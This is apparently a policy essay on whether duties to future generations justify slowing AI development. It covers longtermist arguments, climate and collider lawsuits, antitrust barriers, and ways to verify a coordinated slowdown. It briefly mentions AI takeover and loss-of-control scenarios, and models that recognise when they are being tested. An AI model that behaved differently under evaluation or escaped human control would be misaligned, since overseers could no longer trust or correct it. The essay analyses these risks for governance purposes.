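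Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon enough. He thinks that hopes of humanity growing wiser are vague, and that space colonies would help against asteroids but not much against a hostile superintelligence. He leaves open whether AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single system able to manage other risks. This matters here because many people who fear AI think of superintelligence as a single dangerous transition. If people survive it with AI systems they can trust, those systems might protect them from engineered diseases and war for a very long time. But a single system in control of everything could also be the permanent takeover that people fear.

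Even someone who mostly agrees with Thorstad may have to take the time of perils seriously. If the risk fell to 0.01% after two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries. A 1% chance of that adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value, 16 times what the simple model gives. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead as saying that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years. But the case for reducing risk then depends heavily on an outcome that one thinks very unlikely, and many people are reluctant to make large sacrifices on that basis.

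### Effects that nobody can foresee

Nobody in 1500 could have predicted how their choices would affect people in 2026. If long-run effects are so unpredictable, a duty to bring about good ones may be impossible to fulfill. MacAskill and colleagues treat this as the first concern longtermists have to answer.

Extinction is an exception, because nothing can reverse it. People can be confident that preventing it this century would affect the year 3000, provided humanity would otherwise have lasted that long. A permanent takeover would have similarly lasting effects. It is much harder to know whether a particular policy makes either less likely. A slowdown, for example, could give the lead to a less careful developer. But that uncertainty is about the coming years, and it applies to protecting the living as much as future generations, since a policy that fails to reduce the risk of extinction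 this century protects neither group from it.

A separate difficulty arises over the long run if a policy makes extinction less likely but a bad future more likely. For example, governments might reduce the danger from competing companies by giving one agency control of all advanced AI, and a later ruler might use that control to stay in power permanently. Living people might reasonably accept this risk to save their own lives, but the trade could be terrible for their descendants.

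Jonas thought that when people's power to act exceeds their ability to foresee the results, their ignorance is itself a reason for restraint. This is a reason to prefer reversible steps to irreversible ones. It counts against both racing to build a system that nobody could shut down and setting up a permanent authority to prevent such a system from being built.

### What the interests of the living already justify

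Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety. They calculate from Ord's estimates that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in the next decade in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

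In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect these to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the measures would be worth their cost even if nobody else were counted.

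The 0.1-point figure is Shulman and Thornley's own judgment, although they consider 0.5 a better estimate. Most of the money would go to vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases, with perhaps $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The calculation is therefore a good argument for safety research and better pandemic defences, but it does not show whether a government should slow AI.

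Shulman and Thornley think governments should not count future generations in full in this calculation. If preventing extinction were overwhelmingly important, a government could justify cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation. Voters would reject such a policy. It would also achieve little more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, they argue, because the cheapest and most effective measures already pass that test. They do think governments should fund things that mainly help later generations, such as shelters from which survivors could rebuild, as far as citizens are willing to pay. An average contribution of $5 per American per year would raise $1.65 billion.

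This account is convincing for safety spending, where the first few billion dollars probably do the most good. It is less convincing for the pace of AI, because living people could die as a result of slowing down. Suppose again that a year's delay means 30 million more deaths from diseases that AI would have cured. If only living people count, the delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by almost 0.4 percentage points to save as many people as die because of it. If 800 billion future people count equally, it has to reduce the risk by less than 0.004 points. Even with the 40 billion future people of Thorstad's high-risk world, about 0.06 points would be enough. Counting future generations may therefore make little difference to how much a government should spend on safety research but a large difference to how long a delay it should accept.

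### Could caution wrong them too?

Slowing AI might also harm people not yet born. Greaves, who takes the danger of extinction seriously, thinks AI could lift billions out of poverty. A child born in 2035 who dies of a disease that AI would have cured without the slowdown loses as much as a patient who dies of it today.

For later generations, a delay is very different from a permanent ban. People born in 2200 would lose almost nothing if AI's benefits arrived in 2050 instead of 2040. If humanity would otherwise last 8,000 years, as in the example with 800 billion people, ten years is about 0.1% of that. A ten-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points would be worthwhile for humanity as a whole, even if life during those ten years were worth nothing.

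A permanent ban could be a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, if it kept humanity from ever achieving most of what it could. Rawls's principle is less demanding, since people can have just institutions without superintelligence. On the rights view, future people could complain if a ban left them in poverty or sickness that AI would safely have ended, but not merely because they were less rich than they might have been. They could also repeal a ban they considered a mistake, unless their predecessors had made that impossible.

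Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development may make an existential catastrophe less likely overall, even if it raises the risk in the short run. A society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous stage, and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. If this applied to AI, slowing its development could put future generations in more danger.

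But their result applies to technology that speeds up equally in every sector, and the developers fear that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the means to control them. Thorstad also points out that an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger and assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. But the risk from AI comes mainly from the technology itself, and countries tend to spend too little on safety when most of the benefit goes to others.

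## Future generations in law

A government that neglects future generations breaks the law only if a statute, constitution, treaty or established custom among states obliges it to protect them, and a moral duty alone is not enough. Many official texts mention future generations, but most are promises that no court can enforce, and lawmakers wrote the binding ones mainly with the environment in mind.

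### Declarations and statutes

UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) comes closest to addressing extinction. It states that present generations should strive to ensure that humankind continues, and that scientific and technological progress should not compromise the survival of the human species. A developer that knowingly ran a 10% risk of extinction would act against both provisions. But a declaration, unlike a treaty, creates no legal obligations, so nobody could sue the developer for ignoring it.

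World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) in September 2024. They pledged to harness the benefits of new technology and "mitigate the associated risks through effective, inclusive and equitable governance at all levels". The Declaration never mentions AI, and its promise on technology became vaguer during the negotiations. The United Nations' *Co-facilitators' zero draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) called for mitigating the risks "in a constructive and safe manner", and a later draft described "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy technology" as necessary, but the final text contains neither phrase. The General Assembly will review progress in its 83rd session, which starts in September 2028, a slow timetable for anyone who shares Christiano's fear of an irreversible loss of control within three years.

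The Declaration defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". Taken literally, this covers people born under a permanent AI takeover but leaves out those whom extinction would prevent from ever living, since they would inherit nothing. Finneron-Burns's contractualism has the same gap.

Under the Maastricht Principles, future people have human rights, and states should prevent foreseeable violations of those rights, including violations by companies. According to FLAC's *Signatories Adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, 58 experts adopted the 36 principles in February 2023 to clarify existing international law. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* lists the unpredictable consequences of rapid AI development among the threats that have drawn attention to the subject. But no government adopted the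 principles, and Maastricht University lists them among its expert opinions, so a judge may find them persuasive but does not have to follow them.

Wales has gone further by putting a duty into statute. The National Assembly for Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* (2015) requires public bodies to set objectives for the country's well-being and take all reasonable steps to meet them. They must also try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. A commissioner advises and assists them. The duty is binding, but its wording is so general that a breach is hard to prove. In 2019 a judge who refused a challenge to a school closure called the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". The Act also applies only to Welsh public bodies, which neither train nor regulate the most capable AI models.

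### How a German court protected later freedom

Climate cases are a better guide to what a court might do, because judges have had to decide in them whether governments were acting too slowly. In the best known, *Neubauer*, young people and others challenged Germany's 2019 climate act. The act required greenhouse gas emissions to fall 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, but postponed most of the planning for the years after that.

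The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) rejected the claim that the state was failing to protect people's lives and health. The court finds such a failure only if a government has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable, completely inadequate or far short of the goal. Germany had a plan, though the complainants considered it too weak.

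The complainants won on a different argument, about freedom. Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, which meant the state would eventually have to stop adding to global warming. Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so any temperature limit implies a fixed emissions budget. Government advisers had estimated Germany's budget at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, to give a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The act allowed a little over six billion tonnes by 2030.

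People living in Germany in the 2030s would then have had less than a billion tonnes left, at a time when almost everything they did still caused emissions. The state might have had to restrict travel, heating and industry suddenly. The court held that one generation may not use most of the budget while making little of the effort if that leaves later people with drastic losses of freedom. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan the reductions after 2030, so that people would have time to develop alternatives, but it did not set a stricter target for 2030. Parliament responded within months and also raised the 2030 target to 65%.

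The young complainants in *Neubauer* succeeded because they expected to live through the 2030s themselves, although the case is often described as a victory for future generations. The court held that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights. The state has a duty to protect them, but they have no right that anyone could assert for them in a constitutional complaint.

### What states owe one another

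In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, answered a question from the General Assembly about states' duties to protect the climate for present and future generations. The *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) is not binding, but it sets out the judges' unanimous view of states' existing legal obligations.

Under that law, a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent activities in its territory from causing significant environmental harm elsewhere. A state that makes a serious effort and fails has not broken this duty. A serious effort includes assessing risks, taking precautions and consulting other states. It also includes regulating private companies, as *What the ICJ's historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (Winzer and Adolph, 2025) points out. States must cooperate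 too, because separate efforts may achieve little.

*ICJ Issues Landmark Opinion On Climate Change* (Lavaud, 2025) describes intergenerational equity, the idea that each generation should deal fairly with later ones, as a principle for interpreting other rules. A court could apply a state's duty of care more strictly because of this principle, but whoever brings the case must first show that the duty exists.

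### What carries over to AI

The German court's argument about delay applies to AI in some ways. If governments let companies develop dangerous systems freely now, later governments may have to impose much harsher limits at short notice. They might have to shut down data centres after hospitals and banks have come to depend on them. Some steps are also irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, just as nobody can yet remove most of the carbon dioxide from the air.

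Both courts also accepted that states may have to act before the science is complete. The German court held that legislators must take account of sufficiently reliable signs that serious or irreversible harm is possible. The attack on Hugging Face and METR's doubts about Anthropic's safeguards could count as such signs for loss of control, though they are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction.

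The German court rejected the excuse that other countries were still polluting, and said Germany had to act at home and seek agreement abroad. Supporters of an AI slowdown give a similar answer to people who say China will not stop. But a cut in Germany's emissions usually reduces global warming a little, while slowing one country's AI companies may let a less careful competitor take the lead, which could increase the danger. A court would find it hard to order a government to slow down alone if that might make its own citizens less safe.

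The German argument also depended on the state's constitutional duty to act on climate change. That duty made later restrictions on emissions legally unavoidable, so the judges could treat a generous allowance now as a threat to future freedom. Germany's constitution has no comparable clause on AI. A complainant would have to rely on the state's general duty to protect life, and the claim based on that duty failed in *Neubauer*.

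### What does not carry over

Courts in climate cases could rely on agreed science. The International Court of Justice set a strict standard of care partly because it considered the risk to the climate "indisputably established" by the UN's panel of climate scientists. AI experts, by contrast, disagree about whether the danger is close to zero or above 10%, and the *International AI Safety Report* cannot offer an agreed probability. The duty may still apply despite this uncertainty, because the severity of the possible harm counts as well as its likelihood, but it is much harder to say how much a government must do.

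The German judges could also compare emissions with the temperature limit in the climate act, which was based on the Paris Agreement. No treaty limits how capable AI may become or how much risk a developer may take. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which countries began signing in 2024, requires them to assess and manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no such limit. Without one, judges would have to decide for themselves how much AI development was too much, and they would probably leave that to legislators.

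States can have duties even without a treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument of some high-emitting countries that the climate treaties alone defined their obligations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). The customary duty to prevent environmental harm grew out of a broader principle that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. The Court applied that principle in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it held Albania responsible after mines in its waters killed British sailors, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. A lawyer could argue that the United States violates the same principle if it leaves companies free to build AI systems that the companies themselves say could escape human control.

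Causation would be another obstacle. Germany emits just under 2% of the world's greenhouse gases each year, so a court can at least estimate its share of the problem, but the danger from AI has no comparable unit of measurement. If a company builds a model using a rival's published method and the model causes a disaster, it is unclear how much of the harm is due to the rival, the company or the governments that regulated neither. Under the 2025 opinion, a state owes compensation only if its wrongful act has a sufficiently direct and certain causal link to the injury, and after an existential catastrophe there might be no court left to award compensation.

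Duties to assess risks and consult other countries are more useful, because a state can break them before anyone suffers harm. In 2010 the Court found that Uruguay had broken a treaty by not properly notifying and negotiating with Argentina before authorising pulp mills on a shared river, although Argentina had not proved that the operating mill polluted the river. A government that allowed a dangerous training run without assessing the risk to other countries might face a similar complaint if a court extended these duties from the environment to AI.

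### The lawsuits against a particle collider

No court appears to have decided whether failing to act on catastrophic AI risk breaches a duty to future generations. The closest precedents are lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that opponents feared would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth.

Germany helps to run the collider, and a German woman asked the country's courts to make the government limit the collider's energy. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear her complaint, but it said that the worse the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could cause harm on an "apocalyptic" scale, that outcome must be practically ruled out according to current science. Where experts seriously discuss such a danger, or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take suitable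 precautions and withdraw from the project if it is taking part.

*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported that the plaintiff lost because she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen. Most physicists thought the danger had been disproved, and even the minority claimed only that it had not been disproved. The judges held that isolated warnings are not enough, since a state that had to disprove every warning could never allow an experiment. An American court dismissed a similar lawsuit for lack of a "credible threat of harm" (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*).

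Someone suing over AI would start from a stronger position. Many AI researchers give extinction or a similarly bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and some of the people developing AI are among the most worried. A German court that applied its rule literally could hardly accept a 5% risk as "practically excluded".

But the rule comes from a short decision by three judges, who ruled against the complainant and left the scientific assessment to the government as long as it did the work responsibly. Germany also helps to run the collider, whereas private companies, mostly in other countries, train the leading AI models. A government that did nothing would be much easier to challenge than one that did too little, and the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A complainant would therefore have to show that this protection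 was completely inadequate or fell far short, which the complainants in *Neubauer* failed to do.

### Where the companies are

German law has little power over OpenAI or Anthropic, and American law is less helpful to people who want the state to protect them. The US Supreme Court held in *DeShaney* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from private violence. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people argued that the government's support for fossil fuels violated their constitutional rights. Federal courts ended the case without a trial, after an appeals court held that judges could not order the broad changes the plaintiffs wanted. A similar lawsuit over AI would probably fail for the same reason, even if the judges believed the danger was real.

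Other countries could not easily take the matter to the International Court of Justice, because neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. The General Assembly could instead ask for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on nuclear weapons in the 1990s. In the nuclear weapons opinion, the judges recognised that these weapons could destroy all civilisation and were a serious danger to future generations, but they could not decide whether using them would be illegal when a state's survival was at stake. A government that considered advanced AI essential to its survival would probably cite that as a justification too.

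## Whether a slowdown can be agreed and checked

Courts are unlikely to order a slowdown, so companies and governments would have to agree on one, and competition makes that hard. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each make the choice that is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

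### Why each company keeps going

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gets one more point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing down together.

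Penalties can change this. If a regulator takes 2 points from any company it catches racing, slowing down becomes the better choice once the chance of detection is above 50%. If the penalty is 10 points, any chance above 10% is enough. Penalties only work if someone can detect racing, and detection alone doesn't help if the companies face the choice only once.

Companies that expect to face the same choice repeatedly can punish each other for breaking promises. If A breaks its promise, B can race in every later round, and A gets 1 each time instead of 3. With these scores, A should keep its promise if the chance of another round is always above one in three. This threat is least effective when it is most needed, because a company that expects its next model to decide the race has little reason to worry about later rounds.

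Fear of a shared disaster also affects the choice. Suppose that if either company races, the risk of catastrophe takes an average of 2 points from each company. A now gets only 2 points by racing against a rival that slows down, so it would rather slow down too. But if B races anyway, A still does better by racing. Each company then wants to slow down if it can be sure that the other will, so reliable checks might be enough without any penalty. Lawfare quotes one market-leading company describing its own position this way, expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so.

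A company whose leaders think the danger is imaginary is still playing the original game, though, and will race unless someone makes it stop.

### Amodei's three steps

In the first step of Amodei's plan, each developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

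Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic, and has publicly criticised its risk reporting, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run. Amodei seems to accept part of this point, since he wants governments to require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators.

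In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In his November essay, Amodei suggests one such limit, a waiting period during which a developer is barred from using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

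Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days and must wait before using each one for capabilities research. With a 14-day wait, it can use each model for 76 days before the next one is ready. With a 60-day wait it gets 30 days, and with a 90-day wait its research always relies on the previous generation. Even a 90-day wait would only slow recursive self-improvement, because older models would still help with the research.

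The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei asked countries to start by agreeing not to let AI build biological weapons, working out how to verify what models can do, and setting common standards for testing, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Biological weapons are a sensible place to start, because no government gains if terrorists in another country can make them.

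### Safety bars and speed limits

Pachocki would make shared safety standards a condition for further development. A waiting period is easy to define, but it applies equally to a company that has solved its safety problems and one that has ignored them. Under Pachocki's approach, a company could move as fast as it could show its models were safe, which would reward good safety research. But somebody has to judge the evidence, which is harder when models can recognise that they are being tested. A law could combine the two by setting a minimum wait and extending it for companies that have not met the safety standard.

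The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by results, as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability appears in a country or in the world. This definition is the closest to what people fear, but a regulator would have to predict a model's capabilities before its developer had trained it.

Altman has been less specific. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he told the Security Council that governments accountable to their people must shape the most important decisions, and that rival countries have cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology. OpenAI published a more detailed plan for the United States in June. Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the plan would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI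 calls "reverse federalism". Those laws focus on disclosure and incident reports, so copying them would make developers more open without slowing them down.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Airlines cannot legally agree to fly fewer planes, for example, because passengers would pay more. An agreement among AI companies to delay new models could look similar. Courts treat the plainest such agreements as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

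Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation, such as testing one another's models. Lawfare has published a proposal that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

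Such guidance would help joint research more than a joint slowdown. In 1978 a society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court refused to consider the argument, because antitrust law's rule of reason does not let competitors defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim.

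*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways to arrange a pause after a model shows dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers share one auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

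The two versions that rely on an agreement among competitors carry the greatest antitrust risk. A legal requirement avoids that risk because each company would be obeying the law.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". A broad exemption could let the largest companies agree on prices or shut out a newcomer while claiming to discuss safety. But this is a reason to write the exemption narrowly, or to legislate instead, since antitrust law already allows competitors to lobby together for a new law.

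### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are hard to hide. A run on 100,000 chips, each needing at least a kilowatt including cooling, would use 100 megawatts or more, about as much as 80,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could also keep a register of who owns the chips. The Chip Security Act, in its original 2025 form, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. Amodei supports the bill, according to Mowshowitz.

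Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre that answers customers' questions can look much like one that trains a new model, so inspectors would need access to its records or to monitoring devices on the chips. Only people inside a company can check a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, because breaking it requires no new building or extra chips. They would have to see who is using the new model and for what. It would also help if employees could safely report violations.

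New algorithms leave the least trace, and they gradually make the other checks less useful. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years. A legal limit on the size of training runs would therefore have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. A treaty based on counting chips would be easier to enforce if countries agreed on it soon.

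### Inspectors at the missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is an encouraging precedent for inspections. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. For 13 years, American inspectors were stationed at a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors at one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory kept making a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could scan cargo leaving the factory.

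The treaty shows that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept each other's inspectors at sensitive sites. It also shows that inspectors can sometimes tell a forbidden activity from a similar permitted one, as they would have to in a data centre.

But missiles are large, whereas a model's weights fit on a few hard drives, so the precedent supports an agreement on large data centres much better than one on algorithms. Neither country was earning money from these missiles, while companies expect to make fortunes from the research that a slowdown would restrict. The negotiations also took six years, including a Soviet walkout, which would be too slow if Christiano's three-year estimates are roughly right. The treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile.

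### Where governments stand

The United States opposed new international rules on AI at the Security Council in September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new structures of global governance. The economic stakes help explain this position. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

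China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said all countries should be free to choose their AI technology. He warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models. Amodei, who spoke at the same meeting, wants democracies to coordinate with one another and keep advanced chips from China, which is close to what Fu warned against. Promoting open models also conflicts with pacing AI development, because nobody can recall a model once it has been openly released.

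The two governments were more cooperative with each other. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Economic officials had earlier discussed early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control. The statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use different names for the technology, because Trump prefers "super intelligence". An incident channel does not limit how fast AI is developed, but governments that want to verify an agreement later will need some way to discuss suspected violations.

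Britain wants a single set of global safety standards. In 2027 it will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 cannot make binding law, so the compact would depend on governments keeping their word.

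The strongest binding rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only for research in its American offices.

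California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and their test results, and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's fines of up to $1 million per violation are unlikely to influence a company that raised $81 billion in its share sale. None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models.

The US Congress has passed no comparable law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January and may try to pass one. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain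 liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

### What has happened since September

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee this work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

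The accord adds no legal duties and does not address slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The outside auditors are a step towards Amodei's plan, but the companies face no fine for ignoring them. Because the accord is not a law, it also cannot protect the companies' meetings from antitrust claims.

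Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The fixes are useful, but the number of them suggests that the systems needed a lot of work. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would take up at least half of it.

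OpenAI has also paused training, but neither company has promised to wait for the other, and no rule stops a third from using the time to catch up.

### Would a slowdown help a less careful rival?

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose slowing down, because they think the least careful developer would then win. Suppose the leading developers run a 10% risk of catastrophe at full speed and 5% if they slow down, while a careless rival runs a 20% risk. If slowing down gives the rival a chance p of getting there first, when it would otherwise have had none, the total risk is

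5% × (1 − p) + 20% × p

This is below 10% as long as p is less than one in three. On these invented numbers, a slowdown is worthwhile even if it might let a rival win, as long as that remains fairly unlikely. The limit should be lower for someone who would consider the rival's victory a disaster even if its AI were safe, as Amodei would if the rival were an authoritarian state.

The size of p depends on how far ahead the leaders are, which is a problem for Amodei's plan. He hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, but says democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If Chinese models are only months behind, that lead is too short to provide even one extra year.

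Export controls on chips could lengthen democracies' lead over China in AI, and democracies could use each extra month to work on safety. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and can keep it if they do not help China catch up. But China may be less willing to negotiate with countries that are trying to hold it back, and if it responds by building its own chip industry, its chips will be harder for foreign inspectors to count. The United States could also offer to ease the controls in return for inspections.

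If the leader slows down, its followers may slow down too, since they save time by copying its methods. This works only if the leader can keep its research secret during the slowdown, which is why Christiano wants better security first.

The last reply is that a Chinese company that lost control of a superintelligent system would endanger China along with everyone else, so China's government has its own reason to want limits. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on this scale call for rules that extend beyond any one group of countries, and proposes a UN process on verification before the next major leap in capability. Whether China would take part depends partly on whether its leaders believe the danger is real, and American officials who call it a hoax make China's participation harder to achieve.

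The race is most intense, however, among American companies. Congress could set the same limits and penalties for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI without China's consent. The AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to start with American companies. Such a law could slow them by as much as their lead over China allows, while a longer slowdown would require a larger lead or an agreement with China.
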